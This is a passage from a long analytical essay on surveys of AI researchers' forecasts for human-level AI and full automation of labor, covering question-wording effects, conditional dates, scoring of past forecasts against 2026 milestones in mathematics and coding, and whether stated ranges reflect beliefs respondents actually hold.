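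The survey doesn't ask how likely such a disruption is, but the answers imply how likely it would have to be. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, that everyone sees the same risk of disruption, and that a disruption would prevent the event within the period. Then

chance of FAOL = (1 − chance of disruption) × chance of HLMI

For 20 years the mean answers were 12.3% and 34.7%, so the chance of disruption would have to be about 65%. For 10 years they were 6.0% and 18.3%, so the chance would have to be about 67%. Researchers would have to think science is about twice as likely as not to break down within a decade, but that there is almost no further risk in the decade after.

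Probably few of them think this. A more ordinary worry, such as a 10% chance of disruption within 20 years, would lower the mean chance only from 34.7% to about 31%. The assumption may explain a little of the difference, but not most of it.

### Is it the questions about jobs?

Respondents also estimate when four specific jobs will be automated, and then do the same for one of the last occupations to be automated, just before the question about full automation of labor (FAOL).

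The 2016 answers suggest that the question about the last occupation matters, because respondents seem to have given nearly the same answer to it as to the FAOL question. The median dates for the two questions matched except at 50%, where they were 100 and 90 years away, and the fixed-years answers were almost identical.

Dating FAOL by the hardest job to automate is sensible, since all occupations are automatable only when the last one is. But nobody asks the HLMI group to name the hardest task and date it. If they think about typical tasks, or about impressive ones that AI has recently mastered, they will give dates that are too early for *every* task. Alternatively, searching for the hardest job may lead people to give FAOL dates that are too late. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because everyone who dates FAOL has first gone through the list of jobs.

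Thinking of the hardest job can't be the whole explanation, however. Respondents reach the question about the job of AI researcher before they have to think of a last occupation, but in 2016 the median 50% date for that one job was ten years later than the date for HLMI, which covers every task. The fixed-years answers also put the job later than HLMI.

AI research is the respondents' own work, so they may know its difficulties unusually well or be reluctant to imagine losing it. They also gave earlier dates for the other three jobs than for HLMI. Still, their answers about the job of AI researcher suggest that people picture something more demanding when they think about a job than about tasks.

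### The case that these are two different events

Perhaps respondents don't regard a job as a bundle of tasks. "Task" can suggest something short and well specified, such as translating a page or fixing a bug. A job also involves deciding what needs doing, managing a project for a year, and dealing with whatever goes wrong. A researcher could expect that by 2047 machines will be able to do any task someone gives them, and still doubt that machines could run a hospital department without help in 2100.

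The preprint of the survey paper adds two other possible readings, which the team thought of while testing its questions. People may include physical work when they think about jobs but not when they think about tasks. They may also give the year when they expect employers to have replaced their workers, although both definitions specify feasibility, not adoption.

Some forecasters accept that the two milestones differ. A co-author of the first LEAP report called the view that tasks and occupations are equivalent "reasonably disputed" in a reply to Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

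The HLMI definition covers every task, however long or vague. Running a hospital department is paid work, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't count. The two events differ only if respondents use a narrower meaning of "task" than the questionnaire gives them. This is quite plausible for people completing a whole survey in 15 minutes, and it fits the AI researchers' answers better than the other explanations do.

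If this interpretation is right, 2047 is the date by which researchers give even odds that machines could do something less than all human work, and 2116 is the relevant date for questions about jobs.

AI Impacts could test these explanations with small changes to its survey. It could leave out the questions about single jobs for a random half of the FAOL group, add the assumption about science for a random half, and ask some of the HLMI group to name the hardest task before giving dates. It could also ask the same people about both milestones to see whether they think FAOL can come later than HLMI, although some would probably adjust their second answer to fit the first.

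### One curve for both questions

Adamczewski, by contrast, considers HLMI and FAOL two wordings of one question and combines the answers into a single curve. More people answered about HLMI, so Adamczewski resamples the FAOL answers until both questions have equal weight, then takes the median of everyone's curves. The combined curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

The band around this curve covers the middle half of respondents, and by 2103 it runs from a 25% chance to a 100% chance. So a quarter of respondents give at most a 25% chance that machines will be able to do everything by then, while another quarter are practically certain of it.

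The reason for pooling is practical. Adamczewski expects readers to remember one headline number whatever the survey team does, and thinks that publishing two lets people choose the one that suits them. To see which they chose, Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven of them reported a date for HLMI or FAOL:

| What the article reported | Number of articles |
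|---|---|
| HLMI only | 6 |
| Both | 1 |
| FAOL only | 0 |

Seven articles are a small sample, but all six that gave only one of the results gave the one for HLMI. If their writers had chosen by coin toss, that would happen only once in 64 times. They could not easily have missed the later date, since the survey paper's abstract gives both. Some may have had a good reason for their choice, such as HLMI being closer to what they mean by AGI, but their readers were given only 2047 and were not told that a small change of wording would have added most of a century.

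Adamczewski also discusses the objection that part of the width of the pooled curve's band comes from differences in wording, so it is misleading to call all of it disagreement among experts. A purist might instead call expert opinion undefined or unstable. Adamczewski replies that useful results require some aggregation, and that the survey team already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. Anyone who rejects pooling on principle would have to separate those too.

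This reply works only if HLMI and FAOL are the same event. The two question formats share a definition, so the average of their answers is at least an estimate of one date. But if half of the respondents were predicting when machines could do any well-specified task, and the other half when machines could do any job, then 2073 is a compromise between the two forecasts and doesn't estimate when either event will happen.

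The late end of the pooled curve also depends heavily on using the median. In 2110 the survey team's averaged curves are at 80% for HLMI and just under 50% for FAOL. An equal mix of them would be at about 65%, well below the 80% that Adamczewski's curve reaches in 2103. Quoting both 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL would be safer.

### Dates that come with a condition

A condition in the question can move the dates too. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 dates for AGI apply only if most of the LEAP panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

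To put back the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century, multiply each conditional chance by 0.8. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is exactly halfway between 50%, in 2050, and 75%, in 2065, so if the chance rises steadily in between, even odds arrive in about 2057. The other dates follow in the same way:

| Chance | Year if the panel agrees before 2100 | Year without the condition |
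|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2039 | about 2042 |
| 50% | 2050 | about 2057 |
| 75% | 2065 | about 2091 |

The condition makes the 25% date only 3 years earlier but the 75% date about 26 years earlier, so the forecast looks much narrower as well as earlier. The 2091 figure is the roughest of the three because the institute published no conditional date beyond 2065, so the calculation has to assume that the probability rises steadily from then to the end of the century.

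The date of 2057 also assumes that the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This matters little, since a constant yearly chance over those 15 years would give 2056. A more serious assumption is that one person holds all the median views. Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, and panelists who doubt that AGI will come this century may also be the ones who would date it late. The proper method is to do the multiplication for each panelist and then take the median.

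The result is also sensitive to the 80% figure. With the same conditional dates, a panelist who gave a 60% chance of agreement would not reach even odds until about 2077. One who gave less than 50% would not reach even odds before 2100, though their median answer to the question about the year would still be 2050.

The superforecasters' median chance was also 80%, and their conditional 50% date was 2047. The experts' dates with and without the condition therefore differ by more than twice as much as the experts' and superforecasters' dates do.

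ESPAI's HLMI dates are also conditional on science continuing undisturbed, but readers can't remove that condition because the survey never asks how likely it is to hold. LEAP asks for both the conditional dates and the probability that their condition holds, so readers can combine the two to remove the condition.

### Forecasting a vote

The LEAP question asks panelists to predict what the panel will agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to score their accuracy eventually, and a majority vote gives it a definite answer, whereas people may still argue about whether a system counts as AGI after it has arrived. But the voters could be wrong or slow, so a forecast of their vote is not quite a forecast of AGI.

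The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through an example with another of LEAP's questions, about whether AI progress by 2030 will be slow, moderate or rapid. Suppose that a panelist puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. She thinks that if progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and that if it isn't, there is still a 20% chance. Her forecast of the vote should be

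0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

If she expects the panel to be wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the event happens, her forecast should be 28%. Both figures are above 23% because, when an event is unlikely, there are more chances for a false alarm than for a miss.

For likely events, the error is in the opposite direction, and the forecast is too low. A panelist who is 80% sure of AGI this century, and who thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not AGI arrives, should give the vote a 74% chance. Under the same assumption, a panelist who gives the vote an 80% chance would be about 88% sure of AGI itself. The median expert may therefore be somewhat more confident than the published figure suggests. If the majority took five years to recognize AGI, every date would also be five years too late.

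LEAP's question about the speed of progress, from its first wave in 2025, was even harder to interpret. LEAP asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

In November 2025 Bouchard pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who thinks 30% of the panel will choose a scenario writes 30, whether they are 51% or 99% sure. Similarly, a candidate whom forecasters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a far higher than 55% chance of winning the election.

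titotal adds that the best answer even depends on the scoring rule. In a version of the same example, the panelist with a 23% belief should predict a share of about 35% if the institute scores by squared error, which it does, but about 20% if it scores by absolute error. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later said that he had misread the question.

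By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The team defended the design by saying that researchers can check such forecasts later, and said the correction does not greatly affect the report's main findings. That is fair for a report with 18 questions, but this question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and nobody can now tell how each panelist read it.

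The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability of a majority, not the size of the vote. But it still relies on the panel's judgment, and people judged the slow scenario in the earlier question very differently. Bouchard thought that this scenario, in which AI can do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs by 2030, already described something close to AGI. According to the LEAP author who replied, some people thought it had come true by 2025. If people can differ that much over a page of description, the panel's vote that AGI exists may come years before or after the event that ESPAI's respondents have in mind.

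Bouchard also worried that such an ambitious "slow" scenario would push every answer towards faster progress. As Bouchard argued, nobody can measure this effect from one version of a question. ESPAI's dates look less stable than LEAP's partly because AI Impacts randomly varies its wording and publishes the differences. Wording can matter far more for other questions about AI and the future. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they filled in "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. However, AI Impacts knows of no other study that found so large an effect. The LEAP author replied that the panel includes its own tests of wording and that the team will publish more about them.

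## How the stated ranges have fared against what happened

It is too early to score the HLMI dates. The 2016 aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so the fact that it didn't is almost no evidence for or against the forecast. But machines have reached many of the survey's narrower milestones, such as winning at poker.

### Two ways to keep score

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the 10–90 ranges, and it should be about 80% if the ranges are well calibrated. It is hard to measure because many of the events haven't happened yet. If an event happened tomorrow, a range of 2030 to 2090 would prove too late, but the same range can't be shown to be too early until 2090 has passed. Coverage measured in the first years after a survey therefore includes most of the events that happen before their ranges begin but misses most of those that happen after their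 ranges end.

The Brier score suits fixed-years answers, because each of them is a probability for a definite date. It is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened by that date and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 30% scores 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't. Lower is better. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Both tests need many independent events, and AI milestones tend to arrive in groups. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of becoming able to do each of five tasks within a year. The chance that it becomes able to do all five is 1 in 100,000 if the tasks are independent, but 1 in 10 if they all depend on the same advance. In the second case, a forecaster who sees all five happen has made one mistake or had one piece of bad luck, not five.

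Under a standard formula, n outcomes with an average correlation of r are roughly equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With 32 tasks and a correlation of only 0.2, that is about 4. Nobody knows the real correlation, but with so few independent outcomes, a well-calibrated group's ranges could easily contain 60% or 100% of the results.

### The 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts for 32 narrow tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. ESPAI counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore therefore allowed a year for a lab to do each task, and compared the probability that respondents gave for it being feasible five and a half years after the survey with whether machines had publicly done it by February 2023.

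By Levermore's judgment, machines had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and the forecasts implied about 9. The Brier score was 0.21. Levermore used the median fixed-probabilities answers and rounded each chance down to the last probability whose date had passed, with 10% as the minimum. His published table is enough to rebuild the score:

| Chance after rounding | Tasks | Done | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
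| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. Levermore also scored some altered forecasts for comparison, and the last two rows below add two simple rules:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Respondents' medians | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times as far away | 0.25 |
| Every date 1.5 times as far away | 0.27 |
| Every date 1.2 times closer | 0.24 |
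| Every date 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |
| 31% for every task | 0.21 |

Levermore concluded that the experts did fairly well and would have done worse with earlier or later dates. The last row makes this less impressive, because a person who knew only that about 31% of the tasks would be achieved, and not which ones, would have scored the same. Nobody knew that figure in 2016, so the experts deserve some credit for getting the total about right. The shuffled score comes from a single random draw and is a little worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27.

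The penalty for later dates comes partly from rounding. For four of the tasks that machines had done, the forecast gave a 10% chance of success within exactly five years. Moving that date to six years puts it past the cutoff, and Levermore's scores for the later dates match the table only if such tasks are then given a 0% chance. If the lowest chance allowed were 10%, dates 1.5 times as far away would score 0.24 instead of 0.27.

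A single verdict can also change the score. Levermore changed his mind about two tasks, playing StarCraft and explaining game moves, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21, according to Rethink Priorities, the research group he worked for. The whole change came from the verdict on explaining game moves, because respondents had given StarCraft a 50% chance, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whichever way the task is judged.

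In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, Alexander checked the same forecasts by a different method and called them "just right". He estimated the year machines first did each task and compared it with the median 50% date. By his count, six tasks came earlier than expected and six later.

His table actually has eight late ones, three that arrived up to a year late and five that were overdue. It also shows a pattern that the totals hide:

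| Median 50% date | Tasks | Early | On time | Late or overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 2026 | 15 | 6 | not yet known | not yet known |

Respondents were too optimistic about the tasks they thought easiest, such as folding laundry and beating people at Angry Birds. The six tasks that AI achieved earlier than predicted all came from the large group they had predicted were ten years away. So the forecasts were right on average partly because predictions that were too early offset predictions that were too late.

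The ranges seem at first to have held up well. By Alexander's count, machines had done 11 tasks, each within its median 10–90 range, though one only just. The one miss was the Angry Birds task, which machines had not achieved by its 90% date of 2022. The ranges held for 11 of 12 tasks, or 92%, whereas laboratory studies usually find that people's ranges are too narrow.

But only three of the 32 tasks had a 90% date that had passed by then, so few late misses could have shown up. The other four overdue tasks (phone banking, StarCraft, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry) reached their 90% dates in 2026. If machines still couldn't do any of the four by then, coverage would fall to 11 out of 16, or 69%, before counting any other tasks.

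### Tasks that machines could already do

The 2022 forecasts fared much worse. Alexander found that AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the median respondent expected and none later. Eight of the nine came before their 10% dates, all within about a year of the survey. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about three of the 32 tasks would ever come that early.

Some of these dates were for tasks that machines had already done, so they were not really forecasts. AI Impacts had kept every task from 2016 so that the rounds would be comparable. A program called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, and all three of the article's judges agreed that this met the poker milestone, but in 2022 the median respondent predicted 2027 for it. By 2021 machines could also sort unfamiliar images into groups and write simple Python code, and respondents predicted 2025 for both.

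Some respondents might have assumed that nobody would ask about a task machines can already do, and so thought the question meant something harder. They could answer zero years, and a few did. Others may not have heard of the result, since few researchers follow both poker programs and image recognition.

Alexander tested the first explanation, that respondents suspected a trick question, by looking at tasks that machines had not publicly done when the survey closed. ChatGPT came out three months later, and the judges decided that it met five of the milestones as soon as it was released. Respondents had dated those five between four and ten years away, much as they dated other hard tasks, and suspicion of a trick question can't explain those dates.

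These five tasks were probably already feasible under ESPAI's definition at the time of the survey, because a lab needed only a few more months to do them. A researcher outside OpenAI had no way of knowing this, so part of the error may reflect how little respondents knew about unreleased systems. That is a good reason to doubt their shortest dates, but a weaker reason to doubt their dates around 2050. The same system also did all five tasks, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

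Respondents also seem to have repeated the number of years until a milestone rather than its date. Between 2016 and 2022, the median task's 50% date moved three years later, half the time that had passed. Grace and colleagues likewise found later dates in the newer surveys for 15 of the 18 tasks with published forecasts from 2016. People who keep answering "five to ten years" will look accurate when the breakthroughs are about that far away and inaccurate when the breakthroughs are imminent.

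### Mathematics

The largest surprises since 2023 have come in mathematics. ESPAI has three milestones in this area, and their exact wording matters:

- **Theorems:** "routinely and autonomously" come up with theorems and prove them, with results good enough for today's leading mathematics journals.
- **Putnam:** match the top human competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students in which every problem already has a known solution.
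- **Unsolved problem:** given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, solve one "without more input from humans".

The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. The dates below are medians from the fixed-probabilities format for the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and come from the aggregate curve for the 2023 survey.

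| Milestone | 10% date, 2016 survey | 50% date, 2016 survey | 50% date, 2022 survey | 50% date, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 2026 | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 |
| Putnam | 2031 | 2051 | 2027 | by 2033 |
| Unsolved problem | not asked | not asked | not asked | 2050 |

AI met the third milestone in September 2026, less than three years after the survey in which researchers dated it to 2050. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal OpenAI system, that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in finite time. It also presents a version of the proof that a computer can check.

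This closely fits the milestone's wording. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set the system on all six remaining Millennium problems, so it started from a list. Up to 10,000 AI agents then worked for about 88 hours. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems using OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen this work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A strict judge might count such data as human input, though the milestone seems to exclude only help given after the list.

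The Riemann hypothesis is more famous, but its proof fits the milestone less well. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, of Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs. But Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), so Claude did not solve the problem "without more input from humans".

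The theorem milestone is harder to judge. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, which surely counts as routine. But the milestone also requires machines to come up with the theorems, and mathematicians posed the best-known problems that AI has solved. If the October release qualifies, machines reached the milestone within months of the 2016 respondents' median 10% date, at the edge of their range.

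The Putnam milestone is easier. A lab whose system can settle a Millennium problem could almost certainly match the best students on problems with known solutions, and the milestone only requires that this be feasible. It would therefore have been met at least five years before the median 10% date from 2016, but close to the 2027 date respondents gave in 2022.

The 2023 respondents probably gave less than a 10% chance to a solution of a long-standing problem by 2026. Grace and colleagues report a 50% date 27 years away but no probability for 2026, so this figure is an estimate. If the chance is the same each year, the probability by 2026 is about 7%. Another estimate uses the aggregate HLMI curve, which reaches 10% after 4 years and 50% after 24. Stretching it to reach 50% after 27 years puts the 10% date at about 4.5 years, so the probability by 2026 is again below 10%. Both methods also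 give less than 10% for publishable theorems.

A forecast is not refuted when an event it gave a 7% chance happens. The 2023 survey had 39 tasks, and a well-calibrated group would expect about four of them to arrive before their 10% dates. Only two mathematics tasks have surprised forecasters, and those surprises probably share a cause. It is more worrying that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it reached either mathematics milestone. They seem to have misjudged which abilities are hard for machines, which matters for their HLMI dates because HLMI requires even the hardest abilities.

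### Forecasts a few months ahead

LEAP's forecasts have much shorter ranges, so their outcomes come sooner. Two of its questions about AI performance already have at least a partial answer:

| Question | When the panel answered | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
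| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |

The first result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score that the median expert had expected for 2030. But it did so by solving 5 of 15 problems, so two lucky solutions would raise the score by about 13 percentage points.

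The second figure is the time a human expert needs for the task, as measured by the evaluation group METR. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model raised it to 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. That increase was more than four-fifths of the growth the median expert expected by the end of the year. Superforecasters did no better, with a median forecast of 3.5 hours.

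Superforecasters also underestimated progress in mathematics. Williams reports that after the Navier–Stokes proof, they gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was settled in November.

All of these errors are in the same direction, but we can't use them to calculate how often outcomes fell within the stated ranges, because most of the published figures are medians. The errors also all result from the same rapid progress in coding and mathematics.

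Another group's forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI, a research organization, analyzed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on two of five benchmarks, somewhat off on two others, and 20 points too low on the fifth, a test of hacking skills.

Within this group, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than those who expected it later, so the forecasts don't show that people with early HLMI dates understand AI progress better. A person can be wrong about how much the tests have to do with HLMI whether they predict next year's scores well or badly.

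### Has either format scored better?

Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the shortest period in the 2016 fixed-years question was ten years. That period ended in the summer of 2026, so a comparison of the two formats is now possible. Three tasks show how it would work:

| Task, 2016 survey | Chance by 2026, fixed-probabilities | Chance by 2026, fixed-years | Squared errors if machines can do it | Squared errors if they can't |
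|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group unfamiliar images | at least 90% | 50% | at most 0.01 and 0.25 | at least 0.81 and 0.25 |
| Write a Top 40 song | 50% | 27.5% | 0.25 and 0.53 | 0.25 and 0.08 |
| Fold laundry | 90% | 55% | 0.01 and 0.20 | 0.81 and 0.30 |

Machines could group images by 2021, so the fixed-probabilities format did better on that task. Which format did better on the other two depends entirely on whether a judge thinks machines could do the task by the summer of 2026. Wherever the fixed-years group gave the lower chance, it did worse if machines could do the task by the date in question and better otherwise.

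A fair comparison would therefore have to include all 32 tasks and use judges who don't know the forecasts. Choosing tasks because they made the news would favor the fixed-probabilities format, since the news covers breakthroughs but rarely reports that an expected advance, such as a laundry robot, is overdue.

A format could win a fair comparison and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose one format gives a 20% chance for each of many events, the other gives 10%, and 60% of the events happen. The first format wins with a Brier score of 0.40 against 0.49 (lower is better), but its chances were still far too low. Someone who had said 60% every time would have scored 0.24. In general, the format with the higher chance wins whenever events happen more often than the average of the two stated chances. In a period of fast progress, any method that makes dates earlier will therefore look better, even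 one that just halves the predicted wait for every event.

If HLMI arrived in 2028, the fixed-probabilities answers from 2023 would score better than the fixed-years answers, because their median date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2028 rather than 2033. But the median respondent in either format would have given HLMI a 10% chance or less of arriving by that year.

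## Whether the stated ranges express uncertainty that researchers hold

People can sincerely believe forecasts that turn out wrong, so scoring forecasts against outcomes can't by itself show whether researchers hold the uncertainty they state. A researcher who gives a 10–90 range of 5 to 50 years could hold a considered view that they would defend and act on, or could have written down two numbers that came to mind because the survey asked for them.

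### Four tests of a held belief

If a stated range reflects a researcher's actual uncertainty, the researcher should give a similar range when a survey team rewords the question without changing its meaning, or asks it again some weeks later. The range should change when the researcher learns something relevant, and it should guide their choices, such as which bets they accept.

For the betting test, suppose a ticket pays $100 if HLMI exists within 20 years. In 2023 the median answers put that chance at 50% in the fixed-probabilities format and 30% in the fixed-years format. Ignoring interest, the ticket is worth $50 to someone who believes the first figure and $30 to someone who believes the second. If one person's belief changed with the wording, a trader could ask the fixed-years question and buy the ticket from them for $31, then ask the fixed-probabilities question and sell it back for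 $49. The person would lose $18 whether or not HLMI arrived.

ESPAI respondents had no such reason to check their answers, since in 2023 they were paid $50 for taking part regardless of what they answered. Real bets on HLMI would be awkward anyway, because the winner might wait decades and nobody knows what $100 will buy once machines can do all the work.

As a group, researchers do respond to events. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues found that, after trimming the most extreme answers, the average 50% date for HLMI in the fixed-probabilities format came 12.5 years closer (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). The fixed-years dates also came closer, since even they were earlier in 2023 than the combined date was in 2022.

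The waits until a 50% chance of HLMI and of FAOL also both fell by about 35% that year, from 37 to 24 years for HLMI and from 142 to 93 years for FAOL. Researchers answering the two questions gave waits that differed almost fourfold, but they seem to have reacted to the same news in the same proportion. The match may be luck, because between 2016 and 2022 the wait for HLMI became about 18% shorter while the wait for FAOL became about 18% longer.

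If survey answers express beliefs that researchers hold, they should also change when the meaning of the question changes. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* asked its main sample about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. These researchers gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2060. The 2016 ESPAI respondents, averaged the same way, had given a 50% chance by 2058 of a harder milestone, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The easier milestone should have had the earlier date, unless researchers had come to expect slower progress by 2019. Perhaps they had, since the 49 people who answered in both years also gave later dates in 2019, though that shift could be chance.

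Those 49 people also provide some evidence of how consistently researchers answer when asked again, because each answered in the same format both times. But three years is too long an interval to test this well, since a person may have good reasons to change their mind in that time. The median answers hardly moved in the fixed-probabilities format, but medians can stay the same even when individual answers change.

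### The argument from the format gap

The case against held beliefs rests mainly on the test of rewording. It has four premises:

1. Both groups forecast the same event.
2. Random assignment gave the groups the same mix of beliefs.
3. The groups' answers imply different dates.
4. If people read their answers off curves they already held, both groups' answers would imply the same dates.

It follows that in at least one format, many people did not accurately report a curve they already held.

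The first premise holds for HLMI because both groups read the same definition. A parallel argument compares HLMI with FAOL, where the answers differ more. In the 2016 fixed-years answers that AI Impacts published, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. This argument is weaker despite the larger difference, because respondents may think of HLMI and FAOL as two separate events.

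Some people also misunderstood the blanks, probably dividing 100% among the periods instead of giving cumulative chances. In 2023 Grace and colleagues removed answers from 67 people whose probabilities added up to 100% and who had given falling probabilities on another question. If the second blank is for 20 years, someone who divides 100% into 20%, 30% and 50% means a 50% chance within 20 years, but the team would read it as 30%.

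If another 67 people made this mistake undetected, they would be about 5% of the fixed-years respondents. If their answers were each 20 points too low, the mean would fall by one point. The two groups' mean chances at 20 years differ by more than 15 points, so misreadings on this scale would explain little of the gap.

The second premise could fail if one format drove away people with particular views. In 2023, people skipped the fixed-probabilities question about the job of AI researcher more than any other ordinary question, and 90.3% of those who saw it answered. Suppose that a tenth of the fixed-probabilities group had also skipped the HLMI question, and that all of them would have given very late dates. If dates are distributed roughly as the published percentiles suggest, adding these people back would move the median 50% date from 20 years away to about 23, compared with 40 in the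 other format. The fixed-probabilities group also ended up slightly larger than the other, so there is no sign that it lost more people.

Sampling error is far too small to cast doubt on the third premise, so only the fourth remains in question, that people with a definite belief report it accurately. A person could hold a clear view of HLMI and still distort it when turning it into years or percentages. So the argument doesn't show that researchers have no beliefs about the date, or identify which question format fails.

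It also doesn't show how many people the format affects, although the size of the gap gives a clue. Suppose the fixed-years format multiplies the dates of a share s of respondents by a factor f and leaves the rest unchanged. The geometric mean of the group's dates then doubles when f^s = 2.

| Share of respondents affected | Factor by which their dates must grow |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 92% | 2.1 |
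| 50% | 4 |
| 25% | 16 |

The last row doesn't fit the data. If a quarter of people moved their dates sixteenfold, someone with a 10% date 5 years away would move it to 80 years away. Nearly a quarter of the fixed-years group would then have given HLMI less than a 10% chance within 40 years, but Adamczewski's tables show that at most about 15% did. The format therefore probably affects a large share of researchers, and it could affect all of them.

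### Four explanations

Researchers may hold definite beliefs but report them with a bias. In that case, Ana, the invented researcher from earlier, would firmly believe that HLMI has a 40% chance of arriving within 20 years, but something about the fixed-years form would lead her to write 25%. Survey teams could correct for this bias if they knew its size. But the gap between the formats varies in size by milestone, and in 2019 it reversed for many narrow tasks, so no single correction would work.

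Researchers' beliefs might instead be imprecise. Ana might think the chance is somewhere between 25% and 50% and have no grounds for a more exact estimate. Philosophers represent such a state as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Both forms require exact numbers, so she picks one distribution from her set, and any of them would be an honest answer.

Imprecise beliefs would also protect Ana from the trader. She would buy the $100 ticket for less than $25, sell it for more than $50 and refuse to trade at any price in between. However, imprecision doesn't explain why the fixed-probabilities group tends to pick the earlier distributions, so some bias must also be involved. If her beliefs are imprecise, her 10–90 range also leaves out part of her uncertainty, because she would accept several different ranges.

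Researchers might instead work out an answer on the spot. In the 1990s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their values and preferences while answering questions about them. In earlier experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small win over a long shot with a bigger prize, but set a higher selling price on the long shot. Switching from choosing to pricing shifted their focus from the chance of winning to the size of the prize.

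That work was about preferences, and forecasts are different because they can be right or wrong. But the format gap is similar, because two ways of asking the same question get different answers when the answers should agree.

An answer worked out on the spot needn't be arbitrary, because respondents would still use what they know about AI. That could be why their dates moved earlier after ChatGPT. People with similar knowledge can also give similar answers to the same question. For example, ESPAI asks how likely it is that technological progress will speed up dramatically within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. The medians were 20% and 80% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Few researchers can have had a figure in mind before they saw the question, so steady medians are poor evidence that people already held these beliefs.

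Finally, some respondents may have settled views that don't change with the wording, while others improvise. If so, the gap between question formats should be smaller among those who have thought more about when AGI will arrive.

The explanations differ in what they predict for one person whom a survey team questions more than once:

| Explanation | Same format some weeks later | Other format | After seeing that the two answers conflict |
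|---|---|---|---|
| Definite belief, biased report | nearly the same dates | a regular shift | the person chooses the same curve whichever format came first |
| Imprecise belief | dates vary within limits | dates stay within the same limits | the person finds both curves acceptable |
| Answer worked out on the spot | dates vary a lot | large, uneven shifts | the choice depends on which format came first |
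| Mixture | steady for some people, variable for others | smaller shifts for people who have thought more | some of each |

ESPAI can't fill in this table, because it keeps each respondent in one format throughout.

### How much thought lies behind the answers

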